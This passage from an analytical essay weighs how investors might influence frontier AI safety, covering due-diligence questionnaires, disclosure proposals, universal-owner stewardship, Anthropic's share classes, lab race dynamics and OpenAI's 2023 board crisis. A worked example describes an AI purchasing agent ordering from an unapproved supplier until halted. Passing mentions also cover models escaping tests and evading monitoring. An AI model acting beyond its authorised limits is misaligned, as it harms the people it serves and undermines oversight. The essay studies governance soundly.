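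Some venture investors ask more technical questions. UT Ventures' *AI Due Diligence Framework* (2026), from the University of Tennessee, includes questions about a product's error rate in real use and its performance on adversarial inputs, which are designed to make it fail. These questions come close to frontier safety. The framework also treats reliance on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as a commercial danger, with questions about what happens if the supplier triples its prices or cuts off access. Another toolkit, described in Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025), covers dependence on suppliers, data, user trust and compliance. Radical Ventures, which invests only in AI, published a framework in 2023 on social and ethical impact, regulation and technical risk. The Logic's *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new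 tool to help investors* reported a prediction that startups would use the framework more than financiers would.

In a survey of 56 venture investors, nearly three-quarters expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as good. Oliver Nixon of Reframe Venture, which offers training and tools on responsible AI, reports these results in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. Fewer than half of the respondents included responsible AI in due diligence at all, according to UK Private Capital (2026). The organisers distributed the survey through networks for responsible and impact investing, so the figures for the whole industry are probably lower.

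The published material therefore supports Calvello's claim that the industry looks mainly at responsible AI. But investors could be asking about frontier safety in private, and ImpactAlpha reports that American limited partners have begun to ask venture firms directly about AI risk. Almost all of the published material also predates the July incidents.

### A worked example

Suppose a pension fund with $10 billion of assets has committed $50 million to a $1 billion venture fund, or 5% of the venture fund's capital. The venture fund owns an $80 million stake in a startup whose AI agent orders supplies for hospitals, using a model rented from a frontier lab. The pension fund sends Calvello's questions to the venture fund's manager, who passes them on.

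The startup says its head of operations has the authority to halt deployment and can switch off the agent without consulting anyone. It attaches the record of an afternoon in March when the agent began ordering from a supplier that no hospital had approved. The head of operations stopped it after 25 minutes. The startup told the two affected hospitals the same day and kept the agent off until engineers had removed its ability to add suppliers. The answer is satisfactory, even though it admits a failure, because the pension fund can check it with the hospitals.

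When asked who outside the company can confirm that its controls work, the startup names no one. It replies that it uses a leading lab's model, that the lab tests its models extensively and publishes a system card, and that safety is a top priority. This may all be true, but the lab's tests don't show whether the startup's controls work now that the model has hospital passwords and a purchasing budget. The pension fund should ask again for a name and a report. If neither exists, it should ask the manager to commission a test before putting more money into the startup.

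The pension fund's share of the startup is 5% of $80 million, or $4 million, which is 0.04% of the pension fund's assets. Few trustees would spend long on a holding that small. But the venture fund may own other companies that rely on the same model. If they are worth $300 million in total, the pension fund has $15 million exposed to a single failure that forces the lab to withdraw the model. No startup can report that figure, because only the fund manager can see all the holdings.

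### Standard disclosures and the $330 billion estimate

If every investor wrote its own letter, companies would answer the same questions many times, and nobody could compare the answers. Tomei and colleagues propose standard disclosures that investors, insurers, auditors and large customers could all use.

The argument starts from a formula for the value of an AI investment to a cautious investor, E(X) − λσ(X). E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return (a measure of how widely it could vary) and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. If the expected return is $100 million, the standard deviation is $150 million and λ is 0.2, the investment is worth 100 − 0.2 × 150, or $70 million. When the investor knows less than the company, the model multiplies λ by e^(sI), where I is the size of the information gap and s can be positive or negative. If I is 1 and s is 0.5,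 λ rises to 0.33 and the value falls to about $51 million. If s is −0.5, λ falls to 0.12 and the value rises to about $82 million. Poor information can therefore scare investors away from a sound company or, in a boom, lead them to overpay for a dangerous one.

The formula suits ordinary business risk better than catastrophe. The standard deviation counts an unexpectedly large profit as risk, just as it does a loss, and the expected value, E(X), leaves out harm to other people unless the investor adds it.

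Tomei and colleagues list seven subjects for disclosure. Data sources, energy use and open-source practice have little to do with frontier safety, but the other four do:

- the computing power a developer spends each quarter on safety work, compared with training and running its models
- how it intends its models to behave, and how it tries to achieve this
- its methods for understanding how the models work internally
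- the scale, frequency and outcomes of its adversarial tests

The list omits incidents, although the paper mentions incident reporting elsewhere. After July 2026, incidents are the most obvious addition. Tomei and colleagues would ask less of startups than of large companies. They cite research in which a 200% increase in compliance costs turned a startup's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss.

They also suggest how much money investors could redirect. They count $5 trillion in hedge funds, $5 trillion in private equity, $11 trillion in sovereign wealth funds and $12 trillion in US pension funds. If 1% of this went towards encouraging responsible AI, that would be about $330 billion. They contrast this with the $46 million that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, allocated to AI safety in 2023, but concede that the two sums are not comparable.

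The $33 trillion total counts some money twice. When a pension fund puts $1 billion into private equity, the same $1 billion appears under both headings. If half the money in hedge funds and private equity came from pension and sovereign funds, the total would be $28 trillion, and 1% of that would be $280 billion. The double counting matters less than the 1% figure, which is an assumption with no evidence behind it.

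A bigger problem is that investing in responsible companies is different from paying for safety research. When a pension fund sells one lab's shares on the stock market and buys another's, it trades with other shareholders, and neither lab receives any money. Even if the whole $330 billion bought newly issued shares, the labs would choose how to spend it. If they put 1% into safety research, that would be $3.3 billion, about 70 times Open Philanthropy's figure. But that result depends on guesses about both how much capital would go into new shares and what fraction the labs would spend on safety. The $330 billion is the total capital that exists, which is weak evidence of how much would move.

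### Expertise, paperwork and bargaining power

Investors may need outside experts to understand the answers. Railpen accepts that stewardship staff will rarely be AI experts, and only 27% of the venture investors in ImpactAlpha's report thought their firm had enough expertise. Investors often hire experts in other fields. Banks that lend against an oil field, for example, pay independent engineers to estimate its reserves. In the hospital example, a $200,000 outside test would be far too expensive for a pension fund with $4 million at stake but reasonable for a manager with $80 million. The trustee would need to check only that the manager had commissioned the test and acted on it. This would be harder for a lab's own models, because few organisations can test them properly and those that can need the lab's cooperation.

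Questionnaires can also reward companies for good paperwork. PRI's *Venture Capital Responsible Investment DDQ* (2022) lists eight documents to request, nearly all of them policies or reports. When PRI launched a questionnaire for venture funds, its staff members Pandian and Dunbar suspected that most ESG checks on those funds were "light touch".

Cybersecurity offers a mixed precedent. Among the managers that Cambridge Associates reviewed, the share that trained employees in cybersecurity rose from 30% in 2017 to 96% in 2025. The share that reported testing their own systems for weaknesses fell from 88% in 2020 to 70% in 2025, though the sample changes from year to year, so the fall may mean little. Still, training is easy to buy and document, whereas a test may find something expensive to fix. Investors in AI companies should expect the same pattern, with safety policies spreading faster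 than outside tests.

Bargaining power is the most serious difficulty. A startup that many funds want to back can choose the investor who asks the fewest questions, and popular fund managers can choose among pension funds in the same way. Five firms raised 73.1% of all new venture capital commitments in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook (2026). In a survey by ILPA (2026), 49% of limited partners reported somewhat more negotiating leverage than a year earlier, but commenters said the gain was far smaller than they had expected and named top-performing managers as one of the main reasons. A pension fund that rejects such a manager over an unanswered safety question loses the returns, and another investor takes its place.

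Limited partners would have more influence if they all asked the same questions. Pandian and Dunbar describe ILPA's questionnaire as standard in private equity fundraising, and ILPA has expanded it before, adding a section on diversity in 2018, according to its *Due Diligence Questionnaire and Diversity Metrics Template*. A section on AI controls and incidents would reach many managers without any one pension fund having to insist on it. It might not reach all of them. Cambridge Associates notes that some managers send their own questionnaire instead of completing the adviser's, and the managers most in demand can most easily refuse extra questions.

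## The case for stewardship by diversified owners

A third view is that funds that hold nearly every listed company should press AI labs to be more careful than the labs' own profits would justify. They would do this through stewardship, which means using meetings, votes and public statements to influence the companies they own. Due diligence can keep an investor out of a dangerous company, but these funds already own shares in it. If one lab's model damaged hundreds of other businesses, the funds would lose money on all of them, even if the lab survived.

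### Universal owners

James Hawley and Andrew Williams gave the standard account of these investors, known as universal owners, in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). When a factory pollutes a river, its owners save the cost of a filter and other people pay for the damage. A fund that owns the factory, the water company and the farms downstream would pay for either the filter or the damage, so it should want the filter whenever that costs less.

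Railpen describes itself as a universal owner. It defines systemic risks as large-scale threats that investors cannot diversify away because they affect the whole economy. It counts the rapid development of AI among these risks, alongside climate change and wealth inequality.

The 20 largest asset managers increased their share of all managed assets from 32% to 38% in a decade, according to OECD figures in *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Their clients own large stakes in AI companies, whether they meant to or not. Caldecott's *What do investors believe about AI?* (2026) puts seven companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, at about a fifth of the MSCI World index of shares in developed countries. A universal owner therefore shares in AI's profits and in the losses from its accidents, and would lose heavily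 if AI development stopped.

### Skipping a safeguard for $100 billion

Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $100 billion by skipping a safeguard. Skipping it adds a 1% chance of an accident that would wipe out the lab and take $20 trillion off the stock market, including the lab's own value.

Going without the safeguard is a good bet for someone who owns only the lab. The lab has a 99% chance of being worth $1.1 trillion and a 1% chance of an accident that leaves it worth nothing, so its expected value is $1.089 trillion. That is $89 billion more than it is worth with the safeguard. But other companies would lose $18.9 trillion in the accident, and 1% of that is $189 billion. The expected net loss for the market as a whole is therefore $100 billion.

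| Investor | Expected change in its stake in the lab | Expected change in its other shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 1% of the lab and nothing else | +$0.89 billion | None | +$0.89 billion |
| Owns 1% of every company | +$0.89 billion | −$1.89 billion | −$1.00 billion |
| Owns 3% of the lab and 1% of every other company | +$2.67 billion | −$1.89 billion | +$0.78 billion |

The third investor is diversified by any ordinary standard but still gains if the lab skips the safeguard. An investor begins to gain from this once its share of the lab is a little more than twice its share of everything else. Founders, employees, venture funds and many technology funds are far above that ratio.

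The answer also depends heavily on the added chance of an accident. Below 0.5%, even the owner of the whole market should accept the risk, and above about 9%, the lab's own shareholders should refuse it. The two disagree only between those figures. Nobody can currently say with confidence where a given safeguard falls, so a universal owner has to argue from rough estimates, which the lab can dispute with better information.

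### When harm to others counts

European sustainability rules require a company to report anything that passes either of two tests, financial materiality or impact materiality, which counts harm to outsiders. This approach is called double materiality.

Makinde and Lee (2026) add a category, systemic materiality, for factors that affect investments across whole industries or regions. They wrote their briefing, *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, for SHARE, a Canadian non-profit that helps investors press companies on social and environmental issues. In the example, the danger to the lab is financially material, and the $18.9 trillion loss to other companies is systemically material.

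Universal ownership narrows the gap between financial and impact materiality, because harm that a company does to outsiders often reduces the value of something else the investor owns. But an accident that killed thousands of people in a country with few listed companies might barely affect the value of a global index fund. Because the financial loss would be so small, a trustee who thinks those deaths should count would need a moral argument or a legal rule.

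### From a letter to a vote against a director

Investors usually begin stewardship by publishing what they expect of companies. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and the British asset manager Legal & General have each done this for AI, according to *AI Stewardship in Motion*, a February 2026 brief from Majority Action. Legal & General wants companies to name a board member or committee accountable for AI risk and to train the board on it at least once a year.

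Letters and meetings come next. CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, spoke to executives at 18 companies in 2025 about AI's effects on their workers. These talks are private, so outsiders tend to learn of them only when a public document changes. Makinde and Lee report that SHARE's talks with Open Text, a Canadian software company, contributed to a change in its audit committee's charter, which now explicitly covers AI risks. The change gives investors a committee to hold responsible, but it is not evidence that the company's AI became safer.

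If talks fail, an investor can vote against a director. The pension funds of San Francisco's city employees and of Vermont may do this when poor AI oversight has materially harmed shareholders. Railpen would consider it where a company's governance is inadequate and there is evidence of "egregious social impact". All three funds act only after the harm has occurred. That works reasonably well for a company that keeps mishandling customers' data, because the vote may prevent the next failure, but it is useless against an accident that happens once and costs $20 trillion. A near miss like the Hugging Face break-in would not meet San Francisco's test unless shareholders lost money.

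Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams, who work for the PRI, say governments face a similar problem, which they call an "evidence dilemma". By the time proof of an AI risk exists, the harm has usually occurred. They conclude that investors should give policymakers evidence early, even if it is imperfect, and they note that investors were largely absent from the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

Investors can also put their own proposals to a shareholder vote, announce their votes in advance, or refuse to supply money. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who could restrain frontier AI, compares refusing money to Parliament's old power to withhold funds. An index fund mostly lacks that power because it has to buy what the index contains. At Alphabet, it could instead write that it expects a board committee to see Google DeepMind's safety test results before each major release. It could then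 ask the committee's chair about this in a meeting and vote against the chair the following spring if the answer was poor.

### What the frameworks cover

A stewardship team that wanted to do this would look first to the frameworks that investors already share. The largest joint effort on AI is a coalition run since 2022 by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on social and environmental performance. The Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025) reports that the coalition had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion in assets by November 2025. In the Alliance's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI* (2024), the coalition asks technology companies for published ethical principles, board-level governance, evidence that they apply their principles to their products, and assessments of the effects on human rights.

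The coalition can cite some results. By the time PRI (2025) gave it an award, 37 companies had answered its letters and 26 were in active talks. The number of companies in the Alliance's benchmark with public AI principles rose from 33 in 2021 to 71 in 2024. Between those years, ChatGPT was released and the European Union passed its AI Act, so many of those companies would have published something anyway. Still, some told the coalition that it had enabled or hastened their decision.

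The Australian science agency CSIRO and the asset manager Alphinity built a more detailed tool. In *Integrating ESG and AI*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) describe interviewing 28 companies in eight sectors; about a third of the companies they approached declined. The tool has a catalogue of AI uses, ten governance indicators and a set of deeper questions, all tied to 12 environmental, social and governance topics. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the concern that advanced AI systems may not behave as intended, but in their topics they list AI safety as a possible source of damage to a company's reputation.

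Luda Svystunova is head of social research at Amundi, the French asset manager that helps lead the World Benchmarking Alliance coalition. In her key takeaways, she says much of investors' social risk lies with companies that use AI rather than those that develop it.

| Framework | Main AI risks | Loss of control over AI | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRI, in the article by Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams | Concentration of computing power, disruption to jobs, harmful information | Only in a quotation from the UN secretary-general about humanity and machines coexisting | No |
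| Railpen | Ten categories, including bias, privacy, cyberattacks and physical safety | No category; Railpen promises to monitor longer-term developments | In part: AI that helps unskilled attackers write malware |
| CSIRO and Alphinity, in the paper by Lee and colleagues | Twelve topics, from greenhouse gases to board oversight | No topic | Weapons, as a human rights issue |
| SHARE, in the briefing by Makinde and Lee | Bias, misinformation, jobs, energy and water | "Control of technologies", without explanation | No |
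| Amundi, in the takeaways by Svystunova | Changes to work, discrimination, child safety, data centres | A general call for human oversight | "Dual-use applications", without detail |
| World Benchmarking Alliance coalition | Bias, discrimination, privacy | Not among its four requests | Not among its four requests |

The phrase in SHARE's briefing could mean either people's ability to control AI systems or which companies and countries own them. Railpen comes closest to addressing misuse, but it treats cyberattacks mainly as a threat to the company attacked. None of the six would prompt a stewardship officer to ask a lab whether its models have tried to evade monitoring.

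Norges Bank Investment Management's 2023 expectations go further than any of them. The fund expects companies to explain how their AI systems align with human values and intent, to evaluate what would happen if a system failed, and to put extra controls on systems that pose particularly severe risks. It also expects independent verification and regular audits. The fund could put all of these expectations to Alphabet or Microsoft today as written.

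Caldecott, who runs an Oxford project on what AI could mean for investors, addresses catastrophe directly. The project lists 15 questions on which reasonable investors might disagree. Five are about frontier AI, such as whether to slow progress and whether developers should submit to independent audits. The project also describes seven types of investor, and calls those who worry most about catastrophe and loss of control "safety first". It helps investors work out a position but doesn't recommend one.

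### Early movers

Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers, and none of the 25 largest US public pension funds, explicitly mentions AI in its voting policy. San Francisco's and Vermont's smaller funds were the first US public funds to mention it. Majority Action campaigns for this kind of policy, and its brief picks out notable examples without attempting a full count, so it is better evidence of what early adopters do than of how many there are. The finding about the 50 large institutions is easier to trust because their policies are public and anyone can search them.

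European investors have gone further, which Majority Action attributes to the EU's AI Act and a broader legal view of what trustees may consider. But some of the most active have chosen to focus on companies other than the labs. Federated Hermes directs its AI work at small and medium-sized software companies, which give it better access to management and decide how most people encounter AI. That is a sensible way to address bias or poor customer service, but a model that escapes from a test does so at the lab, before any software company has bought it.

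The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought its 62 investors together in six roundtables, carried out 60 interviews, and covered 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia. It asked the roundtables what investors could aim for and do, and what support they would need. The study, published in April 2026, was meant to start a debate about the investor's role, which people who work on AI governance had largely ignored. The participants were mostly stewardship staff willing to spend time on the topic, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than their employers. According to the initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025), its wider finance programme also looks at how AI could cause parts of the financial system to fail, and a universal owner would have good reason to read that work.

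By October 2026, investors with more than $11 trillion had published joint expectations on AI governance. Caldecott reports that these covered principles, board oversight, implementation and impact, the same topics as the World Benchmarking Alliance's four requests. At the PRI's annual conference that month, Caldecott heard many investors call for companies to have AI policies but very few say what the policies should contain.

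### Fiduciary duty

Critics argue that trustees who press for AI safety are pursuing a public goal with other people's savings. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that the benefits a private-sector pension trustee must pursue are financial. In January 2025, a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had been disloyal to its employees by letting BlackRock's ESG goals, among other interests, influence the management of their retirement plan. The judge later awarded no damages.

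Universal owners can answer this objection because they aim for a better return on the whole portfolio. The fund that owns 1% of every company expects to lose $1 billion if the lab skips the safeguard. Spending $1 million to press the lab to keep the safeguard is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A trustee could defend that spending in purely financial terms, but would also have to defend the 1% and the $20 trillion, which in real life would be disputed guesses.

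Asset managers owe a separate duty to each fund's clients, and these duties can conflict. If a lab skips a safeguard, the clients of a manager's index fund might lose while the clients of its technology fund gain. The manager would then have grounds to vote the two funds' shares in opposite directions.

The lab's directors don't have to consider their shareholders' wider portfolios. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued its directors for ignoring the harm the company did to its diversified shareholders' other investments. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company. A universal owner can ask Meta's board to give up $100 billion for the sake of the wider market, but it can't expect a court to make the board agree. Anthropic's directors have more room to agree to such a request because the company is a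 public benefit corporation.

### The retreat from ESG

Stewardship on AI uses the same staff and methods as ESG, which has lost much of its political support in the United States. In February 2025 the SEC's staff said an investor with more than 5% of a company may have to file much fuller disclosures if it pressures management, for instance by making its votes for directors conditional on a policy change. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies while they studied the guidance. In December 2025 President Trump ordered three agencies to curb the influence of proxy advisers.

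Majority Action reports that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have since dropped proxy advisers and will use internal AI systems to help decide their votes, and that Glass Lewis plans to stop offering its standard voting guidelines after the 2026 season. ISS and Glass Lewis had about 90% of the market between them, so someone who wanted investors to take AI safety seriously could once have concentrated on persuading those two firms. Soon they will have to persuade many managers one by one.

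The record on climate is also discouraging. FMG's *What Can Investors Do About Climate Change?* (2026), from the London School of Economics, reports that the idea of investors leading the way to lower emissions has run into "fundamental limits". AI investors at least have fewer companies to deal with, since a handful of labs develop the most capable models while thousands of companies burn fossil fuels.

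Supporters can also make the case without the ESG label. Majority Action expects state laws to help, because investors almost anywhere can safely ask whether a company is complying with the law. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. In Britain, *Recent AI developments*, by the pensions consultancy Hymans Robertson, already presents the Hugging Face break-in to pension schemes as an investment matter, discussing it in terms of operational and systemic risks. Trustees would have to consider those risks even if they had no interest in ESG.

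### Whether ESG questions can reach frontier risks

Even a well-supported stewardship team might ask about the wrong things. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the labs acknowledge "perhaps existential" risks to society, yet the group's new shareholder proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are about what the companies earn on their AI spending. Shareholders can fairly ask about returns, and that question is easier to put to a vote. Investors also struggle to judge the answers they get. *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI* (Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes and colleagues, 2026) says that investors have no common set of indicators for telling companies that manage AI risks well from those that only promise to.

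Some of the information stewardship teams need is in research they rarely use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 AI companies on how they govern risk, including who can stop a release, how staff escalate a concern and whether anyone audits the process. The median score was 20%. Eight of the 12 scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. A stewardship officer who has spent years asking banks about their risk committees would understand all of these items without knowing how a language model works.

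These questions would have been useful to ask OpenAI before July 2026. But good governance scores do not show that a company's models are safe. Anthropic scored highest of the 12, at 49%, and still overlooked its own April 2026 incident until July.

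## The case that investors cannot or will not make labs safer

A fourth view is that investors will not make frontier labs safer, however well they understand the research. Some who hold this view think shareholders lack the power to change what a lab does. Others think investors have influence but use it to make labs go faster. Both could be true, but the evidence for the first is about voting rules and the supply of money, while the evidence for the second is about what investors stand to gain and what they have asked labs to do.

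### Who controls Anthropic

Meta's founder holds most of the company's votes, and Alphabet's two founders together hold most of the votes there. Anthropic has a less familiar structure, with five classes of shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) both describe these classes, drawing on the prospectus.

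| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on almost everything, except the directors the Trust elects | No |
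| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees | Only on certain protections | Not a meaningful one |

Issuing new shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% of the vote at Anthropic. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and their combined holdings are roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, after which they would own about 2% of the company and still control the vote.

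The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of five trustees who, according to Anthropic, own no shares in the company and receive none of its profits. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic as outside counsel, described the trustees in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as experts in AI and ethics. The four in office in October 2026 came from global health, national security, central banking and physics. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) considers them a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

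The Trust's board majority is less secure than it sounds. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the Trust elects three of the seven directors outright, and another three are elected by ordinary shareholder votes, which the founders control. The Trust nominates the seventh, but needs the approval of a board committee that the founders will probably control. If the committee refuses, it can put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

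An empty board seat weakened the Trust further. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, listed the directors in early October. One of the Trust's four appointees had resigned in May and nobody had replaced him, so the Trust's appointees held three of the six occupied seats. The chief executive, a founder, could break a tie.

The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. They could advise against releasing a dangerous model, but to enforce that advice they would have to replace directors, which takes time. It is also unclear whether the board would make the decision. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, says he has seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s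 IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing does show who can pause a release, and advises investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

### What an ordinary shareholder can still do

The prospectus warns Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. The one exception is that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow the split among the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

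Shareholders can still question management, vote against directors as a protest and sue over misleading statements. Delaware law also lets shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose, if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund could easily afford. Winning would be much harder, because the directors need only show that they made an informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could have approved. The company must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose.

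Investors' remaining option is to sell. Uyeda argues that unpopular governance lowers a company's share price, but the record of technology companies offers little support for this. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on companies that listed with more than one class of shares, usually to keep founders in control. Since 1980, technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference, since founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on it. That bargaining power also explains why investors accept founder control. Anthropic's existing shareholders had to approve the founders' special share, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven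 Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported, and the structure went ahead.

### If one investor refuses, another will pay

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic. At a panel in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the moderator asked him how to bring investors into the safety conversation. "I don't think investors play much of a role anymore," he replied, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He thought the leading labs had grown too large for private investors to influence. He expected the labs to list their shares soon, and thought that on the stock market someone else would always supply the money that one investor withheld. He thought investors could have changed things five or ten years earlier.

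Tallinn knows both labs' early history, but this was a short answer at the end of a panel and he gave no examples. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a legal ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely and the public supports it. Wanting governments to act gives him some reason to play down the alternatives.

Anthropic's share offering nevertheless went much as Tallinn predicted. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked the underwriter, Morgan Stanley, to postpone it because of safety concerns, according to Investing.com's *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. On 10 November the group published a second letter, urging prospective investors to be cautious. The shares began trading nine days later. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about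 $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. If one fund had declined to buy $1 billion of shares, Anthropic would have had to find other buyers for less than 1% of that total. A refusal by several of the largest asset managers would have tested Tallinn's claim better, but nobody has tried it.

### Why rivalry punishes caution

Investors with more power might not use it for safety. In an example with invented figures, two labs share a market worth $200 billion in profit. Each has a new model and can release it now or wait six months to finish testing. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one releases now, it takes 70%. Each early release also costs both labs $10 billion in expected losses, because an accident at either would bring new regulation and public anger on both. This gives the following payoffs, in billions of dollars.

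| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | A gets 100, B gets 100 | A gets 50, B gets 130 |
| **Lab A releases now** | A gets 130, B gets 50 | A gets 80, B gets 80 |

Lab A earns $30 billion more by releasing now, whatever Lab B does. Lab B faces the same choice, so both release now and each earns $80 billion instead of the $100 billion it would have earned if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither lab has to be reckless or badly informed for it to happen, and better safety disclosure alone would not prevent it.

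An investor who owns only Lab A should want it to release now. An investor with equal stakes in both labs should want both to wait, since the labs' combined profit is $200 billion if both wait and $160 billion if neither does. Large index funds are close to this position, so they have the best reason of any investors to want caution. But they also have the least say, because they cannot outvote the founders at Anthropic and have no public shares to vote at OpenAI.

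The result depends heavily on how many customers a faster lab wins. If releasing first captured less than 55% of the market, each lab would do better to wait, even if the other did not. Business customers who cared about reliability could therefore end the dilemma without shareholders. More rivals would probably make it worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that trade safety for speed, and finds that extra teams can increase the danger, as can better information about how capable each team is. Disclosure to investors could therefore increase the danger too, because rivals read the same filings. Investors thus have a reason to ask about test failures and safeguards before asking for details of a lab's progress.

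Labs' own statements fit the model. Tallinn told the panel that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's, Demis Hassabis, had both called for a slowdown at Davos the month before, but "just can't do it alone". Mowshowitz similarly reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company is willing to host outside evaluators by itself but will slow development only if the whole industry does. The company also says it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that labs have made their models more careful about dangerous requests, but that competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions might lead them to reconsider.

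Listing on the stock market could add to the pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes a scenario in which a rival releases a stronger chatbot while Anthropic holds back. Analysts might then call Anthropic slow and too safe, and shareholders would complain on the next earnings call. Investors already expect a lot. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, yet Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that the news lowered its expected value by about 4%. A lab that gave up a quarter's growth to finish testing might lose more value. But SAN points out that investors could pay more for a careful lab, and that other labs would notice if they did.

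### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's investors helped to reverse a board decision in 2023, even though they had almost no formal power. On 17 November the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. According to press reports, it learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did. Other investors had no warning. Under OpenAI's operating agreement, they had no say in who ran the company and were told to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

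Investors found other ways to apply pressure. Within three days of Altman's removal, Microsoft had offered jobs to him, to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and to colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Venture investors pressed for Altman's return, and some explored suing the board. The employees also had money at stake, since the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

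Sam Altman's return to OpenAI after the board dismissed him counts against the claim that investors are powerless, at least in 2023. Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff jobs and the computing power to continue their work, which mattered more than a vote. The episode is less clear as evidence about investors' incentives. Their main public demand was Altman's return, which was good for the value of their holdings. But an independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, so the investors did not clearly override a safety decision. Trust and safety are hard to separate completely here, since Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

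OpenAI has since changed its governance. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board after the dispute and gave up the position in July 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the business, slightly less than Microsoft did at the time, but it alone can appoint and remove the directors. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release, even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

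That is a stronger power than anything Anthropic's Trust has over a single model, but it may be difficult to use. Under OpenAI's internal framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to overrule the chief executive. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". As a precaution, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also joined that board in September 2026, with a non-voting place at the business. But the new structure would not stop employees from threatening to leave, or a large partner from offering to hire them.

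### Capital, loans and insurance

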